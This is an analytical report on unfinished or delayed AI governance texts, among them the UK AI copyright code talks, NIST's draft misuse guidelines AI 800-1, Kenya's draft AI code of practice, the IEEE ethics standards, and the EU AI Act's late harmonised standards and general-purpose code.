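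The ruling also suggests that a British code would have had limited legal backing. It would have covered copying that the largest developers do mostly in other countries. Small firms that further train existing models on specialist material in the UK have more reason to care about British law. They are less able to move the work abroad, and clear standard terms would probably have helped them more than they would have helped Google.

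### Licensing deals

AI companies have signed many licences without a code. The UK government cites a count by CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, of deals announced between March 2023 and February 2025. News publishers accounted for 68% of them, image suppliers for 14% and academic publishers for 7%. In 2024 there were 14 deals in which the content provider's parent company was British. The reported values vary widely:

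| Rights holder | Reported value |
|---|---|
| News Corp, from OpenAI | about £40 million a year |
| Smaller news publishers | about £4 million a year |
| Wiley, from several deals | $21–23 million |
| Taylor & Francis, from one deal | at least $10 million |
| HarperCollins | $5,000 per title, split between author and publisher |

CREATe's count starts in the same month that the government promised the code, so timing alone can't rule out an effect. But other evidence suggests that the talks didn't lead to the deals. OpenAI and Perplexity made the most deals, and neither is among the working group members that Complete Music Update named, although that list may be incomplete. Many of the deals also give access to private archives or restricted material that a developer could not collect from the web, and a company would have reason to pay for that under almost any copyright rule. The market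 is also older than the talks. The Publishers Association reported that British academic publishers earned £335 million from commercial data mining licences in 2021.

Lawsuits are a more likely cause, at least for some industries. The music generator Udio signed agreements with Universal Music Group and Warner Music Group after legal disputes with both. Reddit began requiring authorization for automated collection of its posts, sold licences to Google and OpenAI, and has taken action against companies that collected posts without a licence. The threat of litigation remains strong. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new AI copyright lawsuits that month.

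It is harder to tell whether developers license material because they fear lawsuits or because they need good data. American rulings may help. If courts there decide that training is usually fair use, developers should stop paying for material that anyone can read online but keep paying for closed archives. If deals for open material continue anyway, something other than legal risk must be driving them.

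The code's failure may have mattered most to people who still have no licensing deal with an AI company. Groups representing individual creators told the government that their members could not license work to AI companies. The Copyright Licensing Agency and two partner organizations are developing a collective licence for AI training, which would let many authors and publishers license their works together. A code might have led to a similar licence sooner, but only if AI developers had first accepted that they needed one.

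### Opt-out tools

Rights holders now have more ways to tell AI developers not to collect their work. Most major AI companies publish details of their web crawlers, the programs that collect pages, so site owners can block them through robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which provides security and other services to websites, launched a tool that blocks AI crawlers by default.

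European law probably explains more of this than the British talks do. The EU has a copyright exception for data mining that does not apply if the owner of an online work has opted out in machine-readable form. An opt-out signal therefore has legal effect there, and people in the industry designed at least one technical specification, TDMRep, in response to the exception. British law has no such exception, so the parties to a British code would have had to agree on what the signal meant.

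News sites and other publishers also block crawlers because they want to sell access or keep their readers, and they don't need a developer's agreement to do so. Blocking works better against companies that identify their crawlers honestly. The News Media Association told the government that some AI developers disguise their crawlers as human readers or as other companies' crawlers.

### Disclosure of training data

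The two sides came closest to agreeing on disclosure, so if the talks changed companies' behaviour, the change should show up there. But British law still doesn't require developers to disclose what they used to train their models, and the UK government found in 2026 that developers differed widely in what they chose to publish.

The clearest changes have come from foreign law. Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training material. In the official template, providers list the main public datasets, the types of data and the names of any crawlers. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including whether the datasets contain copyrighted material. Both laws apply to companies that sell or offer their systems in those markets, regardless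 of where they trained the systems.

The talks may have helped a few companies prepare, but there is no public evidence that they did, and a developer's lawyers would have had to read the EU template anyway. British rights holders can also use the foreign summaries, but these fall well short of what many of them wanted. Neither law requires a developer to list individual works, so a photographer still can't look up a particular picture.

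## The US draft guidelines on misuse of AI models

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two drafts of NIST AI 800-1, a set of voluntary guidelines for AI developers, but stopped before the final version. Britain's working group never published a text for developers to follow. NIST is the part of the Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards, and it cannot punish companies that ignore its advice.

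The guidelines cover deliberate misuse of "dual-use foundation models", but not accidents. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many tasks. It counts as dual-use if it could also seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make a biological weapon.

### Two drafts and no final version

The guidelines began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to develop guidelines for testing dual-use models and managing their risks. It also required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their red-teaming (testing in which people play the attacker) based on guidance from NIST. Companies could still ignore most of the guidelines, but the reporting requirement would have given part of the text legal backing.

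NIST's new U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote the first draft of the guidelines. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), NIST published it on 26 July 2024 and accepted comments until 9 September. Also on 26 July, NIST finalized three other AI documents that had been drafts earlier that year, so the agency could finalize a draft within months.

The second draft came out on 15 January 2025, with comments due by 15 March. Five days after its release, President Trump took office and revoked the order.

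As of early December 2026, NIST appears to have neither finalized nor withdrawn the guidelines. Its list of current drafts, updated on 2 March 2026, includes AI 800-1, but the list isn't a very reliable guide to their status, because it has both the first version and the second one that replaced it, as well as drafts from as far back as 2019. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's own page, *Guidelines* (2024), dates from the start of the second comment period. A presentation on 27 March 2026 is more informative. In it, NIST (2026) listed the guidelines and related publications of the office that had succeeded the institute. The list had AI 800-2, AI 800-3, AI 800-4 and two further sets of guidelines in preparation, but not AI 800-1.

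### How a developer would follow the guidelines

The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) has seven objectives. A developer should identify possible misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor what users do, and disclose how it manages the risk.

For example, a company might be planning a model that will be very good at programming, and worry that criminals could use it to break into hospital computers and demand a ransom.

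The work begins before training, when the company forecasts what its model will be able to do by studying similar models already in use, which the institute calls proxy models. It looks at how often people have misused them and how well their safeguards have held up. It then writes a threat profile, which describes who the attackers are, what steps they must complete, which of those steps the model would help with, and what harm would follow. The hospital attackers have to find a flaw in the software, write code that exploits it, get into the network, lock the files and collect the money. The model might help a lot with the first two steps and hardly at all with the last. A foreign government might use the same ability differently, so that threat needs its own profile.

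For each profile, the company estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. It should count only the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds beyond what attackers can already do with other tools. If free software finds the same flaws just as quickly, the marginal risk is small. The estimate should also account for how many people might attempt the attack and how well hospitals can defend themselves.

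The company then plans safeguards to match the model's dangerous abilities, explains why they should be enough, and decides in advance what to do if tests show that they aren't. The institute left each organization to apply its own risk tolerance and did not set a level of risk at which a developer should stop. A cautious company and a reckless one could therefore follow the same steps and make opposite decisions about the same model.

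Safeguards on the company's own service don't work against attackers who can steal the model and run it themselves. The company therefore has to protect the weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy. It might limit which employees can access them or require two people to approve access. Some of the institute's firmest advice covers cases where managing the risk depends on keeping a model confidential. A company should then develop the model only when it has sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorized access, and should adjust or halt development if that risk rises.

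Testing can start with cheap automated exercises, such as finding known flaws in sample programs. If the results are worrying or unclear, the company moves on to slower and more realistic tests. Testers should try to get the best performance out of the model by improving prompts, adding software tools or training it further, because attackers may do the same. A red team then tries to get past the safeguards. Its members should have relevant expertise, be independent of the developers, and have at least as much information as an attacker would. If the team has less time or money than real criminals, the company can make its task easier to compensate.

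If the red team gets working attack code out of the model after two weeks, the company could add safeguards and test again, delay the release, or start with a small audience, such as security professionals who would use the model to fix flaws. The institute also suggested leaving a margin of safety, since attackers will keep finding new methods after the release. A company that plans to publish the weights has particular reason to be careful, because it has few ways to undo a mistaken release.

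After the model is released, automated filters can look for suspicious requests and pass some of them to human reviewers. The company should plan its response to an attack, reward outsiders who report weaknesses, and promise not to sue researchers who test the model in good faith. It should also publish regular reports on its tests and safeguards, for example with each major version, but leave out details that would help an attacker. If it confirms that someone has misused the model, it should tell other developers and the organizations that keep databases of AI incidents.

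For each practice, the institute listed records that could show whether a company had carried it out. For red-teaming, these include who was on the team, how much time they had and what access they got. A buyer or an auditor could ask for the same records, even though the guidelines are only a draft.

It would still be hard to decide whether a company had complied, because many of the recommendations begin with "consider" and a company may substitute its own practices. The immature science was a reasonable excuse for this caution. The institute warned that safeguards were often brittle, that there were few ways to judge whether they were adequate, and that a model's performance on a test might not predict what it could do in the real world. A stricter text might have committed companies to methods that didn't work.

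### What commenters asked for

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The institute then added three appendices, one on how to measure misuse risk, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyberattacks. It emphasized marginal risk more and adapted the guidelines for open models, whose developers publish the weights. It also expanded its advice to other companies in the supply chain, such as cloud providers and app stores.

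The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open AI development, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. Marginal risk is especially important to open developers. They give up most of their control over a model when they release it, so their best argument is often that the release adds little to what people can already do.

Other groups got part of what they wanted. In its response to the first draft, the AI policy institute IAPS recommended reorganizing the objectives to follow a model's life cycle, from the first assessment to the analysis of incidents. A diagram in the second draft places the objectives in that cycle, but their order follows it only loosely. The think tank Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for a way to report misuse after release, and for attention to networks of AI systems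 in which one case of misuse could spread. The second draft includes incident reporting, but none of its seven objectives deals with such networks.

The second round was also constructive. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) praised the expanded advice for the supply chain and welcomed several changes that matched its earlier feedback. Most of these groups wanted a fuller or better organized document. They aren't a fair sample of opinion, since people who didn't want the government to publish such guidelines had little reason to suggest edits. Still, there is no sign of the deadlock that ended the British talks.

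### Why the work stopped

NIST does not seem to have explained publicly why it left the guidelines unfinished. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 is an obvious but incomplete explanation. NIST had also cited a statute, the National AI Initiative Act, and a national security memorandum of October 2024 that directed it to issue guidance on managing these risks. It could presumably have continued without the order, because the guidelines were voluntary.

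NIST did not drop the guidelines immediately after the revocation. Two weeks later, on 4 February 2025, it updated its announcement of the second draft and kept the March deadline. Organizations were still taking the process seriously near the end. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) is dated 14 March.

The revocation made the document awkward to finish. The institute had recommended the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a Biden administration document, as further guidance. The whole text also depends on the definition of a dual-use foundation model, which came from the revoked order. A final version would have needed a new basis for that definition, as well as answers to the comments.

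In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department dropped "safety" from the name and also changed the institute's priorities. SSTI, an American nonprofit that follows technology policy, reported that the centre would be the industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. The centre's tasks included voluntary agreements with developers and guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems.

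The new mandate did not rule out guidelines on misuse, which could have fitted under that last task. But the centre put much of its effort into testing models itself. By March 2026 it was evaluating models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, and it had agreements giving it access to some developers' models before release. The government had in effect started doing some of the measurement that AI 800-1 would have had developers do. The most likely explanation for the draft's fate seems to be that the centre still cared about dangerous capabilities but had less interest in advising companies on how to manage them.

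NIST also removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of outside organizations that contributes to its research. According to FedScoop's *A federal AI consortium reemerges with a new name*, NIST said the consortium's changed scope would keep some of the earlier work.

The negotiated British code needed two industries to sign it, and either could refuse. An agency's draft like AI 800-1 needs no signatures, but it still depends on the government wanting to publish it.

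### What the same office has published since

The centre has changed its name again. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" (SI) being the Trump administration's term for AI in general. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it much the same role as before. Its publications since January 2026 include these:

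| Document | Date | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | January 2026 | Running automated benchmark tests | First draft |
| AI 800-3 | By March 2026 | Statistical analysis of test results | Published report |
| AI 800-4 | By March 2026 | Monitoring AI systems after release | Published report |
| Key practices on incidents | October 2026 | AI agents that exceed their instructions | Version 1.0 |
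| SP 2400-801 | November 2026 | Evaluating uplift from AI | First draft |

AI 800-2 is the draft most closely related to the abandoned guidelines. It has advice on choosing and running benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, and on reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* gives 31 March 2026 as the centre's deadline for comments. It is unclear whether NIST has issued a final version since then. The invented company could use AI 800-2 to run its hacking tests properly, but the draft does not cover what to do if the results are alarming.

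The centre returned to a related question in November. Uplift usually means how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. When the task is harmful, this is close to what AI 800-1 called marginal risk. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for public comment until 22 February, so it is at roughly the stage AI 800-1 had reached in the summer of 2024.

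AI 800-3 and AI 800-4 are further along, but neither is a code of conduct. AI 800-3 argues for a particular statistical approach. AI 800-4 organizes findings from workshops and earlier research, and NIST describes it as a way to identify current practices and challenges.

The October document shows that the centre can still issue finished advice to developers. The centre wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian agency for cyber defence. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents, including limiting an agent's access to what its task requires, building ways to shut it down quickly, and notifying the government after an incident.

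These practices can't replace AI 800-1 because they cover a different danger. An event counts as a control incident only if an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed, so the definition would exclude a case where criminals told the invented company's model to break into a hospital. AI 800-1, by contrast, covered deliberate misuse and left out accidents.

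Newer federal advice has therefore replaced parts of the abandoned guidelines. It covers how companies can test a model and what to do when an agent gets out of control. None of the five documents seems to address the central decision in AI 800-1, which is whether a model that could help criminals is safe enough to release.

### Do later documents cite the draft?

If AI 800-1 influenced later rules, some of them should cite it, especially those from the office that wrote it, which had good reason to reuse its own work. The October 2026 practices overlap with the draft on drills, monitoring and access controls. But NIST, NSA and CISA say that they built on existing cybersecurity practice, and the two examples they name are finished NIST texts, the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 and a guide to incident response. They also tie many recommendations to specific parts of the framework. Much of the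 overlap probably comes from ordinary cybersecurity practice, which the AI Safety Institute had also recommended.

The best comparison is with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary text on managing the risks of all kinds of AI systems, which was finalized in January 2023. The AI Safety Institute referred to the framework at least four times in AI 800-1 and took the draft's definition of risk from it. In July 2025 the White House recommended that NIST revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The administration probably wouldn't have asked for these edits if it thought nobody used the framework. In a presentation the following March, NIST still listed the revision as future work but didn't mention AI 800-1.

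The finished framework has clearly remained a reference point within the US government, but there is much less sign that the draft has. This comparison covers only a handful of official documents and none of the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. Even a full count of those frameworks could overstate or understate the draft's influence.

A company can follow guidelines without citing them, and may prefer not to cite them because doing so would encourage outsiders to check its conduct against every clause. Counting citations would therefore miss some of the guidelines' influence.

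But conduct that matches the guidelines is also weak evidence that they had an effect, because the institute was partly recording what companies already did or had promised to do. It described its appendix on measurement as an overview of existing approaches. It also suggested that companies align their public reports with the White House pledges of 2023, the G7's Hiroshima code and the commitments that developers made at the Seoul summit in 2024.

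In its draft guidelines, AI 800-1, the institute advised developers to consider waiving their terms of service for red teams, since those terms normally forbid attempts to break a model's safeguards. By March 2026, the centre's agreements with outside organizations, including frontier developers, could include such a waiver. This is weak evidence that companies adopted the recommendation, because the government's testers needed permission to attack the models in any case and would probably have asked for it without the draft.

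The term "threat profile" in a company's own policy would be a weak clue, because many security teams write threat profiles. The institute's term "proxy model" is less common, so it would be a better one.

People sometimes cite a document despite its draft status. In July 2026 an international network of government AI institutes, including the American centre, published a guide to evaluating AI systems (NAAIMES, 2026). The guide refers readers to several other works, including AI 800-2, for more depth on testing agents. The passage does not mention that NIST had published AI 800-2 six months earlier as a preliminary draft.

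Citing a NIST draft is understandable, because it has an official number and a permanent web address, like a final publication, and may be the most detailed text on its subject. Someone writing a testing guide in July cannot cite a final version that may come out next year or never. The citation is also weaker evidence of outside interest because the American centre is a member, and its staff may have suggested the reference.

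Readers risk treating a draft as settled advice. For AI 800-2, the centre asked commenters to point out errors and to say which practices were established and which were only emerging, so a final version could drop some of those practices. AI 800-1 has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because its two public versions differ considerably. A buyer's contract should therefore name the second public draft of January 2025, not just "NIST AI 800-1".

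## Drafts at standards bodies: Kenya's AI code of practice and the IEEE ethics projects

NIST did not have to announce whether it would finish its misuse guidelines. Standards bodies usually have stricter procedures. They take each project through set stages, and some cancel projects that take too long, so it should be easier to tell when work on a draft has ended. This is largely true of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which began a series of standards on ethical design in 2016, but much less true of Kenya's national standards body, which published a draft AI code of practice in April 2024 and had apparently not finished it by August 2026.

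### Stages and deadlines

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has the best-known procedure. A member proposes a project, and a working group of experts writes a first draft. The responsible committee comments on it, and national standards bodies then vote on a fuller version, sometimes twice, before ISO publishes the standard. Each project has a time limit, usually 18 months to three years. ISO can cancel a project that overruns unless its committee gets an extension.

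An IEEE working group needs a project authorization, which normally lasts up to four years. The group writes a draft, and a larger pool of volunteers votes on it. At least 75% of the pool must return a ballot, and at least 75% of those voting yes or no must approve. A board then checks that the group followed the rules. If the authorization is about to run out, the group has to ask for more time or stop.

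In Kenya, a technical committee at the Kenya Bureau of Standards (KEBS) drafts a standard, and KEBS publishes the draft for comment. The National Standards Council later declares the final text a Kenya Standard through a notice in the official gazette. A code of practice can be a technical standard under this system. *The Re Drafted Standards Bill 2025 Post Public Participation* (Kenya Bureau of Standards, 2025), a proposed standards law, keeps this approach and defines a Kenya Standard as a declared "specification or code of practice".

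In Kenya Gazette's *Gazette Notice No. 15384* (2025), the council declared new standards, confirmed some older ones and withdrew those it had replaced, such as the 2018 standard for ginger paste. But the notice doesn't list drafts that KEBS has abandoned, so a project could end without the public hearing about it.

### What Kenya's draft contains

The Kenya Bureau of Standards (KEBS) opened its draft AI code of practice, DKS 3007:2024, for comment on 8 April 2024 and closed the consultation on 13 June. Kenya also notified the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members tell each other about planned standards that could affect trade. TBT WTO Indonesia's *Notification Detail :: G/TBT/N/KEN/1604* lists "quality requirements" as the objective.

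*Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Code of Practice for AI Applications* (Kenya Bureau of Standards, 2024) contains recommendations for any organization that provides or uses AI, whatever its size. The committee behind it included universities, technology firms, the airports authority, the national library service and a sugar company, but no developer of frontier AI.

Most of the draft is a long table. For each quality an AI system should have, the committee listed what an organization should do and which records it should keep. Nine qualities come under the heading of trustworthiness: robustness, reliability, resilience, controllability, explainability, predictability, transparency, verification and validation, and fairness. Later parts of the table cover risk management, ethics, privacy and the law.

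Under Kenya's draft code, a lender that uses AI to decide who gets a small loan, for example, should choose a simple model where it can, such as a decision tree, and work out which facts about an applicant influenced each decision most. It should set a limit for acceptable bias, test the system against that limit and log complaints from users. Applicants should be able to challenge a decision and to see, correct or erase their data. The lender should also assess the effects on privacy before it starts using the system. An annex adds questions for each party involved, such as where the company that supplied the training data got it.

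This is sensible advice, but the lender would have trouble knowing when it had done enough, because it would choose its own limit for bias and many of the records are broad categories such as "ethical charters". To claim conformance, an organization has to "commit to adopting the identified measures", which could mean promising to do the work later. The next clause is a bigger problem. It addresses firms that develop or manage widely available generative AI with general-purpose capabilities, although the draft's scope covers every organization that uses AI, so the lender could reasonably wonder whether it can claim conformance at all.

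The public draft also needed a thorough edit. It has two annexes labelled C, stray citation numbers after several sentences, and a list of records that refers to a pneumonia-detection example found nowhere else in the text. These small errors suggest that the drafters hurriedly assembled parts of the document from other sources.

### Where the wording came from

The foreword credits three international AI standards, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act. Comparing the wording gives a more complete picture:

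| Part of the Kenyan draft | Closest source | Does the draft cite it? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening and closing of the scope | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organization | Yes |
| Three aims listed in the scope | ISO/IEC TR 24028, on trustworthiness | No |
| Roles of data providers, developers and users | ISO/IEC 5339, on AI applications | Yes |
| Ethical themes | ISO/IEC TR 24368, on ethical and societal concerns | Yes |
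| Robustness measures and most of the conformance clause | Canada's 2023 voluntary code on generative AI | No |

The most surprising passages come from Canada's code, which Canada issued as a stopgap until a planned Artificial Intelligence and Data Act took effect. That act never passed. The Kenyan drafters kept the phrase "in advance of binding regulation pursuant to" but replaced the name of the Canadian act with "existing Artificial Intelligence and Data regulations". As a result, firms are supposed to act in advance of binding regulation made under rules that already exist. The borrowing also explains why a code for all users of AI suddenly narrows to generative AI.

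The odd phrase is good evidence that a voluntary code can shape another government's draft even when the law behind the code fails. But the Canadian code was finished, so its reuse is little evidence of whether people copy unfinished codes, and no evidence of how any company behaves.

Borrowing from international standards lets a company that works in several countries use the same procedures in each. It also means the Kenyan code would probably have had less effect than its length suggests, because a company that already followed ISO/IEC 42001 would be doing much of what KEBS recommends. That company could also hire an auditor to certify its management system. KEBS cites ISO/IEC 42001 with the "KS" prefix of a Kenya Standard, so Kenyan companies seem to have had a finished alternative from the start.

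### Has Kenya adopted it?

The project was still active in January 2025. *Validation of DKS 3007 Code of Practice for Artificial Intelligence*, by Musumba, reports that participants met in Nairobi for four days to address public comments and finalize the text. KICTANet, a Kenyan technology policy network to which Musumba is a consultant, supported the workshop, and a British government programme paid for it. The participants discussed the digital divide and how to fit the code to Kenya's circumstances, so the revised text may be more specific to Kenya than the public draft. KEBS was to publish the standard in the gazette as KS 3007:2025 that March or April.

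Kenya had apparently not adopted the code by early August 2026. It is not among the new standards in the October 2025 notice or the much larger batch in Kenya Gazette (2026), published on 7 August. But the council has adopted texts with higher numbers, which were probably begun later, including a code of practice for fitness instructors (3038), hygiene requirements for tattooing (3039) and a code of practice for the potato industry (3053).

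This does not quite prove that the code is unfinished, because the council could have declared it in another issue of the gazette, possibly one published since August. But *AI laws and regulation in Kenya*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes the code as "yet to be finalised and gazetted". The guide is undated, but it mentions the national AI strategy launched in March 2025, so CMS must have written it after that. Kenya has also told WTO members when it adopted other drafts. TBT WTO Indonesia reproduces one such message, about a 2023 standard for desktop computers used in education. A similar message about the AI code would confirm that Kenya had adopted it.

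KEBS does not seem to have explained the delay. A general shortage of capacity is not a very convincing reason, given how many standards the council adopted in August. Most of the new computing and electrical standards among them came from ISO or the IEC, the equivalent body for electrical technology, and Kenya can adopt those with little drafting of its own. The AI code may be taking longer because it was written in Kenya, so a committee has to answer every comment. KEBS may also be waiting to see what the government does about AI legislation. Both explanations are guesses, and both could be true.

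### A draft that stays on the list

The Kenya Bureau of Standards (KEBS) warned in the letter accompanying the draft, *Cover Letter for Public Review Draft Standards* (2024), that the text "should not be referred to or used as a Kenya Standard". Two weeks after the consultation opened, Product Compliance Institute's *Kenya* (2024) nevertheless announced that Kenya had published a new national standard. The mistake is understandable, because drafters write a standard in the form it will have after adoption, and the foreword to this one begins "This Kenya Standard was prepared by".

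Most later guides correctly call Kenya's code a draft, but they still include it when they describe how the country governs AI. CMS lists it under guidance, policies and strategic frameworks. The consultancy Nemko, on its page *Kenya*, counts it among the country's steps towards AI-specific guidance. In its *AI Watch* tracker, the law firm White & Case at one point expected the code and the national strategy to lay the foundation of Kenyan AI regulation once both were final. The strategy has since come out, and it also cites the draft. EY (2025) reports that the strategy describes Kenya as relying on data protection laws, sectoral policies and "proposed regulations", and gives the draft code as one example of these proposed regulations.

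These descriptions can make the text sound stronger than it is. KEBS drafted a set of recommendations, and the council does not appear to have given them even the status of a standard. Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya* still lists the draft as a "testing requirement". Its timeline ends on 13 June 2024, when the consultation closed, and the status is still "processing consultation". A reader who counts entries in databases like this could easily overestimate how many AI rules Kenya has.

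There is much less sign that companies use the draft. Neither CMS nor Musumba names one that follows it, and no company seems to have said publicly that it does. This is fairly weak evidence that the draft goes unused, because someone writing a legal guide has little reason to look for adopters and the draft has no sign-up list. A company that wanted public credit for responsible AI would also do better to cite ISO/IEC 42001, which buyers abroad are more likely to recognize.

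Kenya's next AI law may bypass the draft. The AI Bill described by EY (2026) would create an independent AI Commissioner, whose tasks would include auditing AI systems and developing "codes of practice and standards on AI governance". The commissioner could take over the KEBS text to save time, or start again. The proposed standards law could strengthen KEBS's position, because it would extend the definition of manufacturing to cover the integration of AI. If both bills passed as proposed, two public bodies might have grounds to write an AI code, and they would need to agree which should finish it.

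### The IEEE's ethics projects

IEEE is an association of engineers whose standards include the one behind Wi-Fi. Its first ethics project was P7000 (the "P" marks a project), and more than a dozen others followed on narrower subjects. By early 2025 at least nine of them had become standards. Each standard's number ends with the year it was approved.

| Standard | Subject |
|---|---|
| IEEE 7000-2021 | Dealing with ethical concerns during system design |
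| IEEE 7001-2021 | Transparency of autonomous systems |
| IEEE 7002-2022 | Procedures for data privacy |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Algorithmic bias |
| IEEE 7005-2021 | Employers' use of workers' data |
| IEEE 7007-2021 | Shared concepts for ethical robotics |
| IEEE 7009-2024 | Fail-safe design |
| IEEE 7010-2020 | Effects of AI on human well-being |
| IEEE 7014-2024 | Systems that imitate empathy |

Some of the IEEE projects are more exact than the Kenyan draft. KEBS recommends that organizations publish what their systems can and cannot do, but it does not say how much detail is enough. IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency for different groups, such as users and accident investigators, so an assessor can test which level a system reaches for each group.

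Other projects had not led to a standard by early 2025. Their subjects included data about children and students (P7004), personal AI agents (P7006), nudging by robots and software (P7008), the trustworthiness of news sources (P7011) and facial analysis (P7013). IEEE may have extended these projects rather than withdrawn them. Work on IEEE 7003 began in 2017 and took about seven years, well beyond the usual four. By that measure, it is too early to conclude after less than three years that Kenya's code will never be finalized.

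The project on children's data, P7004, shows how hard it is to trace what became of unfinished work. In 2021 IEEE published a different standard, IEEE 2089, on designing digital services that suit children's ages. It covers some of the same concerns, including how a service handles a child's data. But it was based on principles from 5Rights, a children's rights organization, and the overlap alone is not evidence that it used anything from the P7004 draft.

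The finished work is easier to trace. IEEE 7000 describes how a design team can find out what matters to the people a system will affect and turn those values into requirements for engineers. In 2022 ISO and the IEC published it jointly with IEEE as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, which brought it to a wider audience, including national bodies like KEBS that routinely adopt international standards. Anyone who wants to use the process can now cite a settled text, though joint publication does not prove that many companies use it.

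An IEEE group that runs late has to ask for an extension, so someone has to decide whether the work is still worth doing. If KEBS faces a similar deadline for its AI code, it has not disclosed it to the companies waiting for the code.

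## The EU AI Act: standards that came late and a code that was finished

No law depended on Kenya's code, so its delay had few consequences outside the standards body. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, sets binding duties in fairly general terms and leaves much of the detail to voluntary standards and codes. European standards bodies were supposed to finish the first set of standards by April 2025. Most were still unfinished in October 2026, and by then the EU had postponed the duties they were meant to explain. A code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models was finished only about ten weeks late, and most of the large Western developers signed it.

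### How the Act relies on voluntary texts

The Act's strictest duties apply mainly to high-risk AI systems, which can affect people's safety, health or fundamental rights. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) includes credit assessment, recruitment and critical infrastructure among its examples. Many of the duties are broad. For instance, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can't tell from those words which tests to run or what score is good enough.

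The EU uses harmonised standards to supply this kind of detail. The European Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks a recognised European standards body to write a standard in support of a particular law. It then checks whether the standard covers the legal requirements and, if it does, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a step lawyers call citation. From then on, any company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirement. A company can use another method but has to show that the method is good enough.

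As the Commission told the Ombudsman, following a standard creates no such presumption until the Commission cites it. A draft therefore gives a company no legal protection, even if it is identical to the version the Commission later cites.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, have separate duties, and the EU chose a code of practice for them. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission had still not requested any standards for these models. The Commission presents the code as a comparable tool, but only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission judges whether they comply. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must still demonstrate compliance with the Act in some other adequate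 way.

### Two missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC, two of the official European standards bodies, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023, the Commission asked them to deliver the standards by April 2025.

That schedule was tight because the law did not exist yet. When the European Commission renewed the request, it noted that the first one had covered its proposal for an AI law. The EU published the final Act in July 2024, after 14 of the 23 months had passed. The committee had been writing standards for legal requirements that politicians were still changing.

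In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of each standard, and how the standards fitted together. These are basic design questions, so the drafts were probably far from finished.

The committee missed the April date, and the Commission issued a new request in June. Sources give two different dates for the new deadline, and the committee missed both. The European Parliamentary Research Service gives August 2025, while the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act*, a September 2025 presentation to national officials, gives August 2026.

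The presentation also gave reasons for the slow progress. The standards were complex and the first of their kind, many of the experts on the committee had never drafted a standard, and participants from more than 20 countries had to reach consensus. These reasons are plausible, but they came from the standards side, which had an interest in blaming the difficulty of the task.

Adopting an existing international standard would have been quicker. The obvious candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that Kenya's drafters had borrowed from. The Commission decided that the standard could not satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system. "Risk" meant different things in the standard and the Act, and their management systems had different purposes. An organization can use the ISO standard to manage risks to its own objectives, while the Act addresses harm to other people.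 A company with ISO certification might still find many of its procedures useful, but they would not give it a presumption of conformity.

### The decision to skip a vote

After experts finish drafting a European standard, it normally goes through two rounds of voting. In the first, called the Enquiry, national standards bodies collect public comments and vote. The experts then revise the text, and the national bodies approve or reject it in a Formal Vote.

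In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed to shorten this process, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They would publish a standard without a Formal Vote if the result of its Enquiry was positive. They also asked the committee to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would give final comments on each draft before its Enquiry. The boards hoped to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

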